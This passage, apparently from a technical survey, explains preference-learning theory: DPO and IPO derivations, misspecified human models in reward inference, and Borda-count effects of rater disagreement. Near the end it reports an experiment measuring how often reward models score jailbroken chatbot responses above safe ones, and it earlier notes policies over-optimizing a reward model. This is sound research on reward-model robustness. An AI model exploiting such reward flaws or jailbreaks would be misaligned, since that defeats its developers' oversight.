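In the systems described so far, the human model affects the policy through a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed that step. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the goal that RLHF already pursues in its last stage. For a single prompt, this is to find the response probabilities π(y) that maximize

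Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is the starting model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from that model. Attach a multiplier μ to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − λ ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − λ + μ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

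where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is therefore itself a Boltzmann distribution, with coefficient 1/λ and with each response weighted by its probability under the starting model. The result was not new. Ziegler and colleagues had used it in 2019 to estimate the highest reward that a policy could earn at a given distance from the starting model.

RLHF thus contains two Boltzmann distributions with different coefficients, β = 1 for the raters and 1/λ for the policy. If a share p of raters prefer A to B, the two combine to give

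π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ)

Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.05 in their main runs. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and 73% of raters prefer A, the optimal policy at that setting produces A more than 400 million times as often as B. It turns a moderate majority into near certainty instead of reproducing the raters' split. Training may stop well short of this optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they compared their policies with the optimal ones.

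Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = λ ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + λ ln Z

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − λ ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

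The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability when A is the response that the rater chose. Training adjusts the language model's probabilities to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. Suppose λ is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response 1.5 times as probable as before and the rejected response half as probable. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11, so the model predicts that raters prefer the chosen response only 53% of the time. To predict 73%, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's would have to grow to about 20,000 times its value before training.

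Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the comparisons the model currently gets wrong have the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, every reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model can be rewritten using this change of variables, apart from a constant for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats RLHF and DPO as two views of the same problem. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than standard RLHF and matched or outperformed it on summarization and short dialogues.

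DPO keeps the whole human model, including every assumption listed above, but its derivation does not depend on the logistic curve. Z cancels in any model whose predictions depend only on the reward gap, so Thurstone's normal curve or the 10% noise term would also work. The exponential in the policy comes from the KL penalty and would remain if raters made a different kind of error.

### When raters are unanimous

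Bai and colleagues wrote that there is "no good reason" to use the reward model's score directly as the reward, and that punishing bad behavior more strongly might work better. The score is a log-odds figure fitted to predict choices, and the likelihood does not require a policy to maximize the average score. Azar, Rowland and colleagues examined what happens when a policy does maximize it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023).

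They defined a family of objectives. The policy generates a response y, and y′ comes from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. The goal is to maximize the average of

Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))

minus the KL penalty, where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. This function is very steep near 1. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.6% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%.

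At a win rate of 100% the function is infinite. If every rater prefers A to B, only an infinite reward gap fits the data, and the best policy never produces B, even if the starting model gave B a substantial probability, perhaps because B is a good answer. This is true for every λ, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% for A that looks like 100% in a few observations. With three labels, all three favor A about half the time. A single label is always unanimous, and most comparisons in the 2020 and 2022 datasets had only one.

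In theory, standard RLHF has the same optimum as DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that it does better in practice because the reward model underfits such data. Developers regularize the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

The argument is strongest for a policy that can adjust every pair separately and trains until the loss stops falling. But a language model's parameters affect many responses at once, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can limit the problem. A separate reward model gives only partial protection. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy's summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

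Azar and colleagues' own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. The policy then maximizes its average win rate, which cannot exceed 1. To turn this into a loss, let h be the change in the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one:

h = ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

Azar and colleagues showed that h should be fitted by least squares to 1/λ when the winner comes first in the pair and to 0 when the loser does. Reversing the pair changes the sign of h, so the two orders together contribute

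(h − 1/λ)² + (−h)² = 2(h − 1/(2λ))² + a constant

Each comparison pulls h toward 1/(2λ), and the loss rises if h exceeds that target. Under DPO, the loss on a comparison keeps falling however large h becomes.

Suppose A and B are the only two responses, and the starting model produces them equally often. The table shows the best policy's probability of producing A divided by its probability of producing B.

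| Raters who prefer A | DPO, λ = 1 | DPO, λ = 0.1 | IPO, λ = 1 | IPO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | about 21,000 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.5 billion | 1.5 | 55 |
| 99% | 99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 1.6 | 148 |

The same λ has very different effects in the two methods, so a developer would have to choose it separately for each. The main difference, shown in the bottom row, is that under IPO, λ still controls how far the policy moves when raters are unanimous.

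IPO also explains disagreement without a hidden reward. Azar and colleagues define a preference probability as the share of people who prefer one response to the other. The method still produces one policy for everyone and counts each label equally. Because it values a response by its average win rate, that value depends on which other responses it was compared with, a dependence the Bradley–Terry model rules out.

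### Later comparisons of RLHF and DPO

The first experimental support for IPO came from small artificial problems. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites a synthetic example in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the claim that DPO can converge to always giving the same response, and attributes IPO's stability to the squared loss. These results confirm that DPO can overfit, but they do not show how much this matters in a large language model.

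Another approach was to keep the preference likelihood and change the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that replacing the KL divergence with a χ² divergence gives an algorithm that is provably robust to overoptimization, unlike standard DPO. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), whereas the χ² divergence averages the ratio itself. A response that becomes 1,000 times as probable therefore adds about 7 to the KL average and 1,000 to the χ² average, each weighted by how often the policy produces it.

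In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) asked when RLHF and DPO lead to different policies if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data and networks that can represent both the true reward and the best policy, the two methods perform equally well. If the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If instead the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT as an example of a large difference in capacity between the two networks, since its reward model had 6 billion parameters and its policy had 175 billion.

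They found a different advantage for a separate reward model when data is limited. If the reward could depend on any of d features but depends on only k of them, then with n comparisons DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to be sparse can have an error of about k log d / n. With 10,000 possible features of which 10 matter, the second figure is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO cannot exploit the sparsity in the same way, because rewriting the reward in terms of the policy can distort its simple structure. This gives RLHF an advantage even when raters are far from unanimous, so DPO might do worse for reasons other than the one Azar and colleagues gave.

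## What a wrong human model does to an inferred reward, 2018–2023

While developers of language models adopted the Bradley–Terry likelihood, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) asked how wrong an inferred reward becomes when people do not choose as the human model assumes, a mismatch they call misspecification. Most of them studied demonstrations, in which each action affects the next, so only some of their results apply to raters who compare two texts.

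### Reward or irrationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) described a person by two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns the reward into behavior, including the person's biases. Boltzmann rationality with a given β is one possible planner. They asked what a machine could infer about the reward from complete data on what the person does in every situation.

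Without further assumptions, a machine cannot infer a person's reward function from their behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward is. A man who buys a doughnut every morning may want doughnuts, or he may want to lose weight and lack self-control. Watching him in more environments does not settle the question, although it does reduce other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits the observations makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

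A common remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Some of the simplest explanations turn out to be absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behavior regardless.
- The person earns a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
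- The person earns −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that contains both a planner and a reward can compute the behavior by applying the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior. Each of these three explanations needs only that program and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation would also have to specify how biased the person is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That probably makes it longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

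Ruling out the absurd explanations does not determine the sign of the reward. Any sensible explanation can be changed by reversing the reward and adding a step to the planner that reverses it back, which leaves the behavior the same and makes the program barely longer. The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. If 73% of raters pick response A, then β = 1 with a reward gap of 0.99 fits the data exactly as well as β = −1 with a gap of −0.99. No number of comparisons can establish that β is positive, meaning that raters tend to pick the better response, so developers have to assume it, which is very reasonable.

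Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree, so people must share normative assumptions.

### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model with only random error cannot represent her underestimate of the work. Assuming the wrong bias may be no better. A machine that models her as overvaluing immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

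"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019) tests whether the planner can be learned from data, using a neural network that takes a task and a reward and outputs behavior. To get around the impossibility result, the paper assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who minimizes the opposite reward also plans consistently. One version of the method therefore also assumes that the machine knows the person's reward in some tasks, and another assumes that the person is close to optimal.

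The tests used 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares, and twelve simulated demonstrators. One type of demonstrator was optimal, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about how often their moves would fail. Each type also had a version that made Boltzmann errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner collected when it pursued the inferred reward, averaged over all twelve demonstrators.

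| How the network modeled the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from optimal behavior | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped, but only with one of the additional assumptions. Shah and colleagues still judged the gain small next to the accuracy lost by planning with a neural network. On the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, against about 87% for learned planners. But that demonstrator was a favorable case for the exact planner, which averaged only 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators and fell to 9% on the one whose only fault was Boltzmann noise.

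### A known bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, examined what a machine could learn if it had the correct model of a person's bias. They simulated biased humans by altering the equation an optimal planner uses to value each state. For instance, one simulated human discounted the future too steeply, and another overestimated its control over random events. In small random decision problems, all but one of the types of bias they tried could make behavior more informative than optimal behavior, given the right degree of bias and enough data.

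In one driving simulation, a machine had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had by watching the car merge. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward was, so the machine learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged there, but drove off the road to overtake if the reward gave enough weight to speed. With this driver, the machine's typical probability for the true reward rose from 25% to about 50%.

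Random error can be informative too, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the reward gap. Chan and colleagues proved that Boltzmann choices can fully reveal a reward even when perfect choices reveal nothing about it. The proof needs only one choice between two options, so the result applies to raters as well as drivers. The benefit of short-sightedness, however, requires a sequence of actions.

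The advantage disappears if the machine has the wrong model of the human. When it treated biased humans as Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial beliefs. The harm from the wrong model was far larger than the differences between correctly modeled biases.

In one gridworld, a short-sighted human considers only the next four steps. She walks to a reward near the bottom of the grid because a reward near the top is beyond her horizon. A Boltzmann-rational human would be unlikely to do this if the bottom reward were much smaller, so the machine infers that it isn't. Suppose going to the top is worth 1 more than going to the bottom, but the machine initially considered it equally likely to be worth 1 less. At β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational human would choose the bottom by mistake about once in 22,000 times, so a single trip makes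 the machine almost certain of the wrong reward. If its human model had included her horizon, its estimate would have stayed at 50%.

Much of this damage comes from overconfidence. At β = 1, the true reward would have kept a probability of 27%. Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model of the bias was often enough. Inference given the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than inference that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did inference that modeled short-sightedness with the wrong formula.

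### How much a small error can matter

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a human model needs to be. They measured error in the human model as the KL divergence between true and assumed behavior, and error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

Their first theorem shows that the inferred reward can still be badly wrong however small the error in the human model. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset, and any bound on the model's error, they can construct a human who differs from the assumed model by less than that bound in every state. Every action in the data is that human's most likely action, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

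The construction changes the human's behavior only around the exact actions in the dataset. In an example from Hong and colleagues, actions and the unknown reward parameter both lie between 0 and 1, and the human is Boltzmann-rational unless the parameter is below 0.001. In that case, the human favors a tiny interval around the observed action by a factor of a billion. If the interval is a trillionth wide, it still contains well under 1% of the human's choices, so the Boltzmann model looks almost perfect. A machine with the true model would take the observed action as overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001. If the action were near 1, a machine with the Boltzmann model would instead infer a parameter near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a human very unlikely in practice.

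Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

Here the divergence is averaged over the states the human visits. Because the bound is on squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward by at least c as the reward parameters change, under both the true and the assumed model. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea by saying that if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make them switch. They also found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

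For a Bradley–Terry comparison whose only parameter is the reward gap g, the curvature is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)). This is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so 2/c is about 44 if gaps can be as large as 3 and about 300 if they can be as large as 5. Suppose the true gap is 3 and the rater's β is 0.8, but the developer assumes it is 1. The rater picks the better response 92% of the time instead of 95%, a divergence of only 0.012. The fitted gap is 2.4, so the squared error is 0.36, within the bound of 0.52.

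The guarantee is weakest for pairs in which one option is almost always preferred, because a small change in the error rate then implies a large change in the reward gap. The 10% noise term that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips breaks the condition, because it flattens the curve for the most surprising labels. The condition also does not generally hold for the parameters of a neural network.

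Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the human model relate to errors in the inferred reward. They used gridworlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Their simulated humans were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning to play. In each case, small errors in the human model were accompanied by small errors in the reward.

Ten people also played the game, and they tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer the landing pad's location from their games. Its estimate improved steadily as its human model moved from near-optimal play toward the people's actual play. This is encouraging, but their play was approximated by a single policy trained to imitate all ten of them, and the reward had only one unknown number.

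### Which errors an algorithm can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how a wrong human model affects the inferred reward when data is unlimited. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the best policy if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though its value of β may be wrong. The causal-entropy model, Ziebart's later version of his path model, also ranks policies correctly only if its noise level is the only thing wrong. An algorithm that assumes optimal behavior tolerates no errors in its human model.

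None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why with three states. For example, a traveler might go straight to a destination or stop at a café on the way. If we modify any reward function by adding 900 for reaching the café and subtracting 1,000 for the step from the café to the destination, the changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. The traveler then behaves identically under both reward functions, so no demonstration can distinguish them. At a discount factor of 0.89, the same change adds 10 to the value of the café route, which may change which route is best.

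A smaller mismatch in the discount factor can do the same harm if the added and subtracted rewards are larger. Skalse and Abate measured the harm with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. The algorithm cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if its discount factor is wrong by any amount, or if it is wrong about how actions change the world.

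This seems to contradict the experiments by Hong and colleagues, in which slight short-sightedness led to slight errors. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward rarely holds in practice and that the log-concavity condition is opaque.

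The two sets of results are compatible because they consider different sets of possible reward functions. The café example needs a reward that gives 900 and then takes away 1,000. Hong's machine could not infer such a reward, because it was estimating only the value of one goal or the position of one landing pad. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still among them. The practical danger therefore depends on how flexible the reward model is, and a neural network that scores every step of a long task is very flexible.

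### Options the person never considered

A human model also needs the right set of options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she does not notice a cheaper, fuller one. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that her reward is 2 higher for the cheap packet or 2 higher for the flashy one. With β = 1, her purchase raises the robot's confidence in the second possibility to 88%, though it reveals nothing about which packet she prefers.

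In gridworld simulations, the median loss from the robot's mistakes about which options the person had considered was zero. The mean loss depended on how the robot's set of options differed from the person's. When the robot's set included everything the person had considered, plus something better, the mean loss was 0.23. When it included something better but left out some of the person's options, the mean loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7.

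The worst results came when the human's choice was the worst of the options the robot considered. In one case, the human could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considered was shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that the human wanted long walks through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward assuming the human has too many options, which makes such a reversal less likely.

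Comparisons mostly avoid errors about which options the rater had, because the developer knows which two responses were on the screen. But a rater who skims a long answer has not evaluated everything in it, so the developer can know the options and still be wrong about what the rater saw.

### Teaching and acting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that a person may do better by teaching a machine than by acting like an expert. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) called a person literal if they simply act on their reward, and pedagogic if they choose actions to inform the machine. They asked which of the two is safer to assume when the machine does not know whether the person is teaching.

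"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that a machine inferring a reward from a person's behavior is more robust if it assumes the person is acting literally than if it assumes the person is trying to teach it. If the person is literal, a literal machine does at least as well as one that expects teaching. If the person is pedagogic and chooses the actions most useful to a literal machine, the literal machine does at least as well as it would with a literal person. Its worst case is therefore at least as good as that of a machine that expects teaching. Tests with human data supported the result.

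In the meal-preparation game of Malik and colleagues, for example, a machine designed to treat the person's actions as teaching may start making the wrong dish if the person pauses only because they are distracted. RLHF's loss function instead assumes that raters answer literally, reporting which response they prefer. A rater who exaggerates to correct a fault in the model will make the inferred reward somewhat inaccurate, but a loss function that treated every answer as a lesson could cause larger errors with ordinary raters.

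### Clips judged by regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters compare the total reward in each video clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the behavior in each clip falls short of the best available.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In clip A, it starts ten steps from the goal and takes three steps toward it. In clip B, it starts four steps from the goal and takes three steps away from it. Each clip has a total reward of −3, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will split evenly. Clip A has no regret, since every step was the best one. Clip B has a regret of 6, because the robot wasted three steps and now needs three more to return to where it was. If the model uses the difference in regret instead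 of the difference in reward, with β = 1, it predicts that 99.8% of raters will prefer A.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted real people's preferences better and led to policies that suited them better. They also proved that unlimited data from raters who follow the regret model can identify a reward equivalent to the true one, which doesn't hold for the summed-reward model in several settings. Their results help explain why Christiano's raters favored any progress toward passing a car in Enduro. They are less relevant to a reward model that gives one score to a complete text, because such a model doesn't add up rewards over steps. They become relevant again when raters judge part of a longer task, such as one reply in a conversation, and may be considering where it will lead.

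### Consistent errors and the value of β

The Boltzmann model of actions draws each error independently. If a driver with a known destination has taken the wrong turn at the same junction four times, a model that gave this mistake a probability of 27% the first time will still give it 27% the fifth time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, applied the exponential to whole policies instead:

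P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

In this model, a person draws one policy and keeps it, so the machine can use early mistakes to predict later ones. In a cooperative cooking game, the model predicted people's actions about as well as models trained to imitate humans, with far less human data. But these predictions rely on a known reward. When the reward is unknown, a consistent mistake can still look like a preference.

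A simpler fix is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate β. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating people's rationality could badly damage the inferred reward. Fitting β to human data improved the results even when the simulated humans had systematic biases. In the gridworld with the short-sighted human, a lower β would have stopped the machine from becoming almost certain after one trip, though it would not have revealed her limited horizon. Choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, so estimating β independently requires some choices for which the rewards are already known. One of the methods Shah and colleagues tried also needed such data.

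This finding is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β does not harm the ranking of policies, because the proof assumes unlimited data of one kind. With only a few observations, β determines how far each one should shift the machine's prior over rewards. When a machine learns from both demonstrations and comparisons, β also determines how much weight one gets relative to the other.

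### From sequences to pairs of texts

When raters compare complete responses and the reward model gives each a single score, there is no discount factor or model of how actions change the world to get wrong, so the café problem does not arise. The bounds that Hong and colleagues derived for specific biases also become much less severe. Their bound for a person who misunderstands the environment contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 10,000 when γ is 0.99 and 1 when only the immediate reward counts.

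Reward models in RLHF also fit raters' biases as if they were preferences. If raters share a bias, more data reduces the reward model's uncertainty without correcting the bias.

The tolerance for a wrong β holds only if β is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose response A has a true reward 1 higher than B's, and response C has a true reward 0.8 higher than B's. A is a long technical answer that is hard to judge, so raters have a β of 0.5 when they compare A with B and a β of 1 when they compare C with B. They pick A over B 62% of the time and C over B 69% of the time, so a model that assumes β = 1 throughout fits reward gaps of 0.5 and 0.8. It ranks C above A, even though A is better and most raters chose the better response in both comparisons. Asking raters to compare A with C would expose the error, but most pairs of responses never appear in a preference dataset.

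## Raters who want different things, 2023–2026

A reward model can rank responses badly even if every rater always picks the response they prefer. This can happen when raters want different things and the data do not record why each rater chose as they did. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data amounts to ranking responses by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

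### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the standard the rater was applying. Momentary errors of the kind Thurstone described also fit the definition, so the theory covers both error and disagreement.

In their main illustration, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

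### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose that a dataset compares all pairs of responses to a prompt equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. At the maximum of the likelihood, the slope with respect to every score is zero. For each response y this means that

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y preferred to z)

where both sums run over the other responses z, and P is the observed share of raters who prefer y. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number it actually has, counting each pair once. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity back to Zermelo's work on tournaments. Zermelo assumed that the results really followed the model, but the fitted scores satisfy the condition even when they do not.

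Adding half a win to each side, for a comparison of y with itself, turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. Because f is the same for every response and increases with t, a response with more observed wins must have a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, which is their Borda count.

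If all raters share one reward and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the Borda order matches the reward order. The two orders can differ when raters have different rewards.

### A minority with more at stake

Suppose 80% of users gain 1 from response X and nothing from response Y, while the other 20% gain 10 from Y and nothing from X. Showing everyone Y yields an average benefit of 2, compared with 0.8 for X. If all raters pick the response they prefer, X wins 80% of comparisons, and the fitted gap favors X by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39. With a small λ, the optimal policy then almost always produces X.

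Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the minority gained only 2 from Y, Y's average benefit would be 0.4 and X would be the better choice, yet the raters would give exactly the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from such data. They also showed that the fitted order is right when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently. The example does not meet this condition because users differ far more about Y than about X.

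They also showed that a response's Borda count is the average, across raters, of its percentile in each rater's own ranking. A rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts the same whether the rater barely notices the difference or cares about it a great deal. This is not always a fault, because maximizing average reward gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Maximizing average reward also requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's, which the pairwise data do not provide.

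### How a third response reverses the order

Now suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 70%. The reward model scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to both B and C. The table compares the raters' choices with the fitted model.

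| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is 18 points off, but the totals match. A's two predicted win rates add up to 120%, and so do its two observed ones.

If the developer removes C from the dataset, the order of A and B reverses. A trailed B by about 0.3 with C present, but leads by ln(60/40), or 0.41, without it. The fitted odds between A and B therefore depend on whether C is in the dataset, even though the model satisfies IIA.

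Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same 60–40 split, with five people ranking three colors, and find the outcome counterintuitive. But B is a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority, and they note the classic complaint that it favors bland options.

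A more serious problem is that the result depends on which responses are in the dataset. C could be a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse. Each paraphrase like this gives B another easy win, and language models produce many near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, which gives less weight in the loss to responses with many close neighbors. The developer then has to decide how to measure closeness.

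Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues estimated how often the mix of comparisons affects the ranking of answers in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). They took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated a reward for each answer within each political group, and computed the Borda ranking under different mixes. Changing the mix altered the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of answers to another was enough to change it. They simulated the comparisons because Pew's respondents had answered survey questions rather than compared pairs.

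### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean μ and a spread s for each response and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero but with the separate spreads that he dropped in Case V. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

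They tested both versions on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labelling which standard each comparison used. They measured hidden context by the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. The first version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The second gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, since the share was lower for the combined data, but their values differ so much that the measure is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version.

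They then examined jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. They counted how often the reward model scored a jailbroken response higher than a safe response to the same prompt. The distributional models could score a response by the mean of its predicted distribution or, more cautiously, by the 1st percentile.

| Reward model | Training data | Scored the jailbroken response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
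|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

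The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when the mean was used. The experiment scored existing responses and did not train a policy on the new rewards.

Caution is useful when a response is unacceptable by one of the two standards. It would not have helped the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant. In the example with X and Y, each response gives at least a fifth of users nothing, so the 1st percentile is zero for both.

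### Why raters can gain by misreporting

When raters answer honestly in the example with A, B and C, B comes first, even though 60% of raters like A best. Suppose some of that 60% claim to prefer C whenever they compare B with C. If a share q of all raters does this, B's average win rate falls to (1.4 − q)/2. A's stays at 0.6, so A moves into first place once q exceeds 0.2. These raters lie only about a pair that does not include their favorite. If A and B were the only responses, they would gain nothing by lying.

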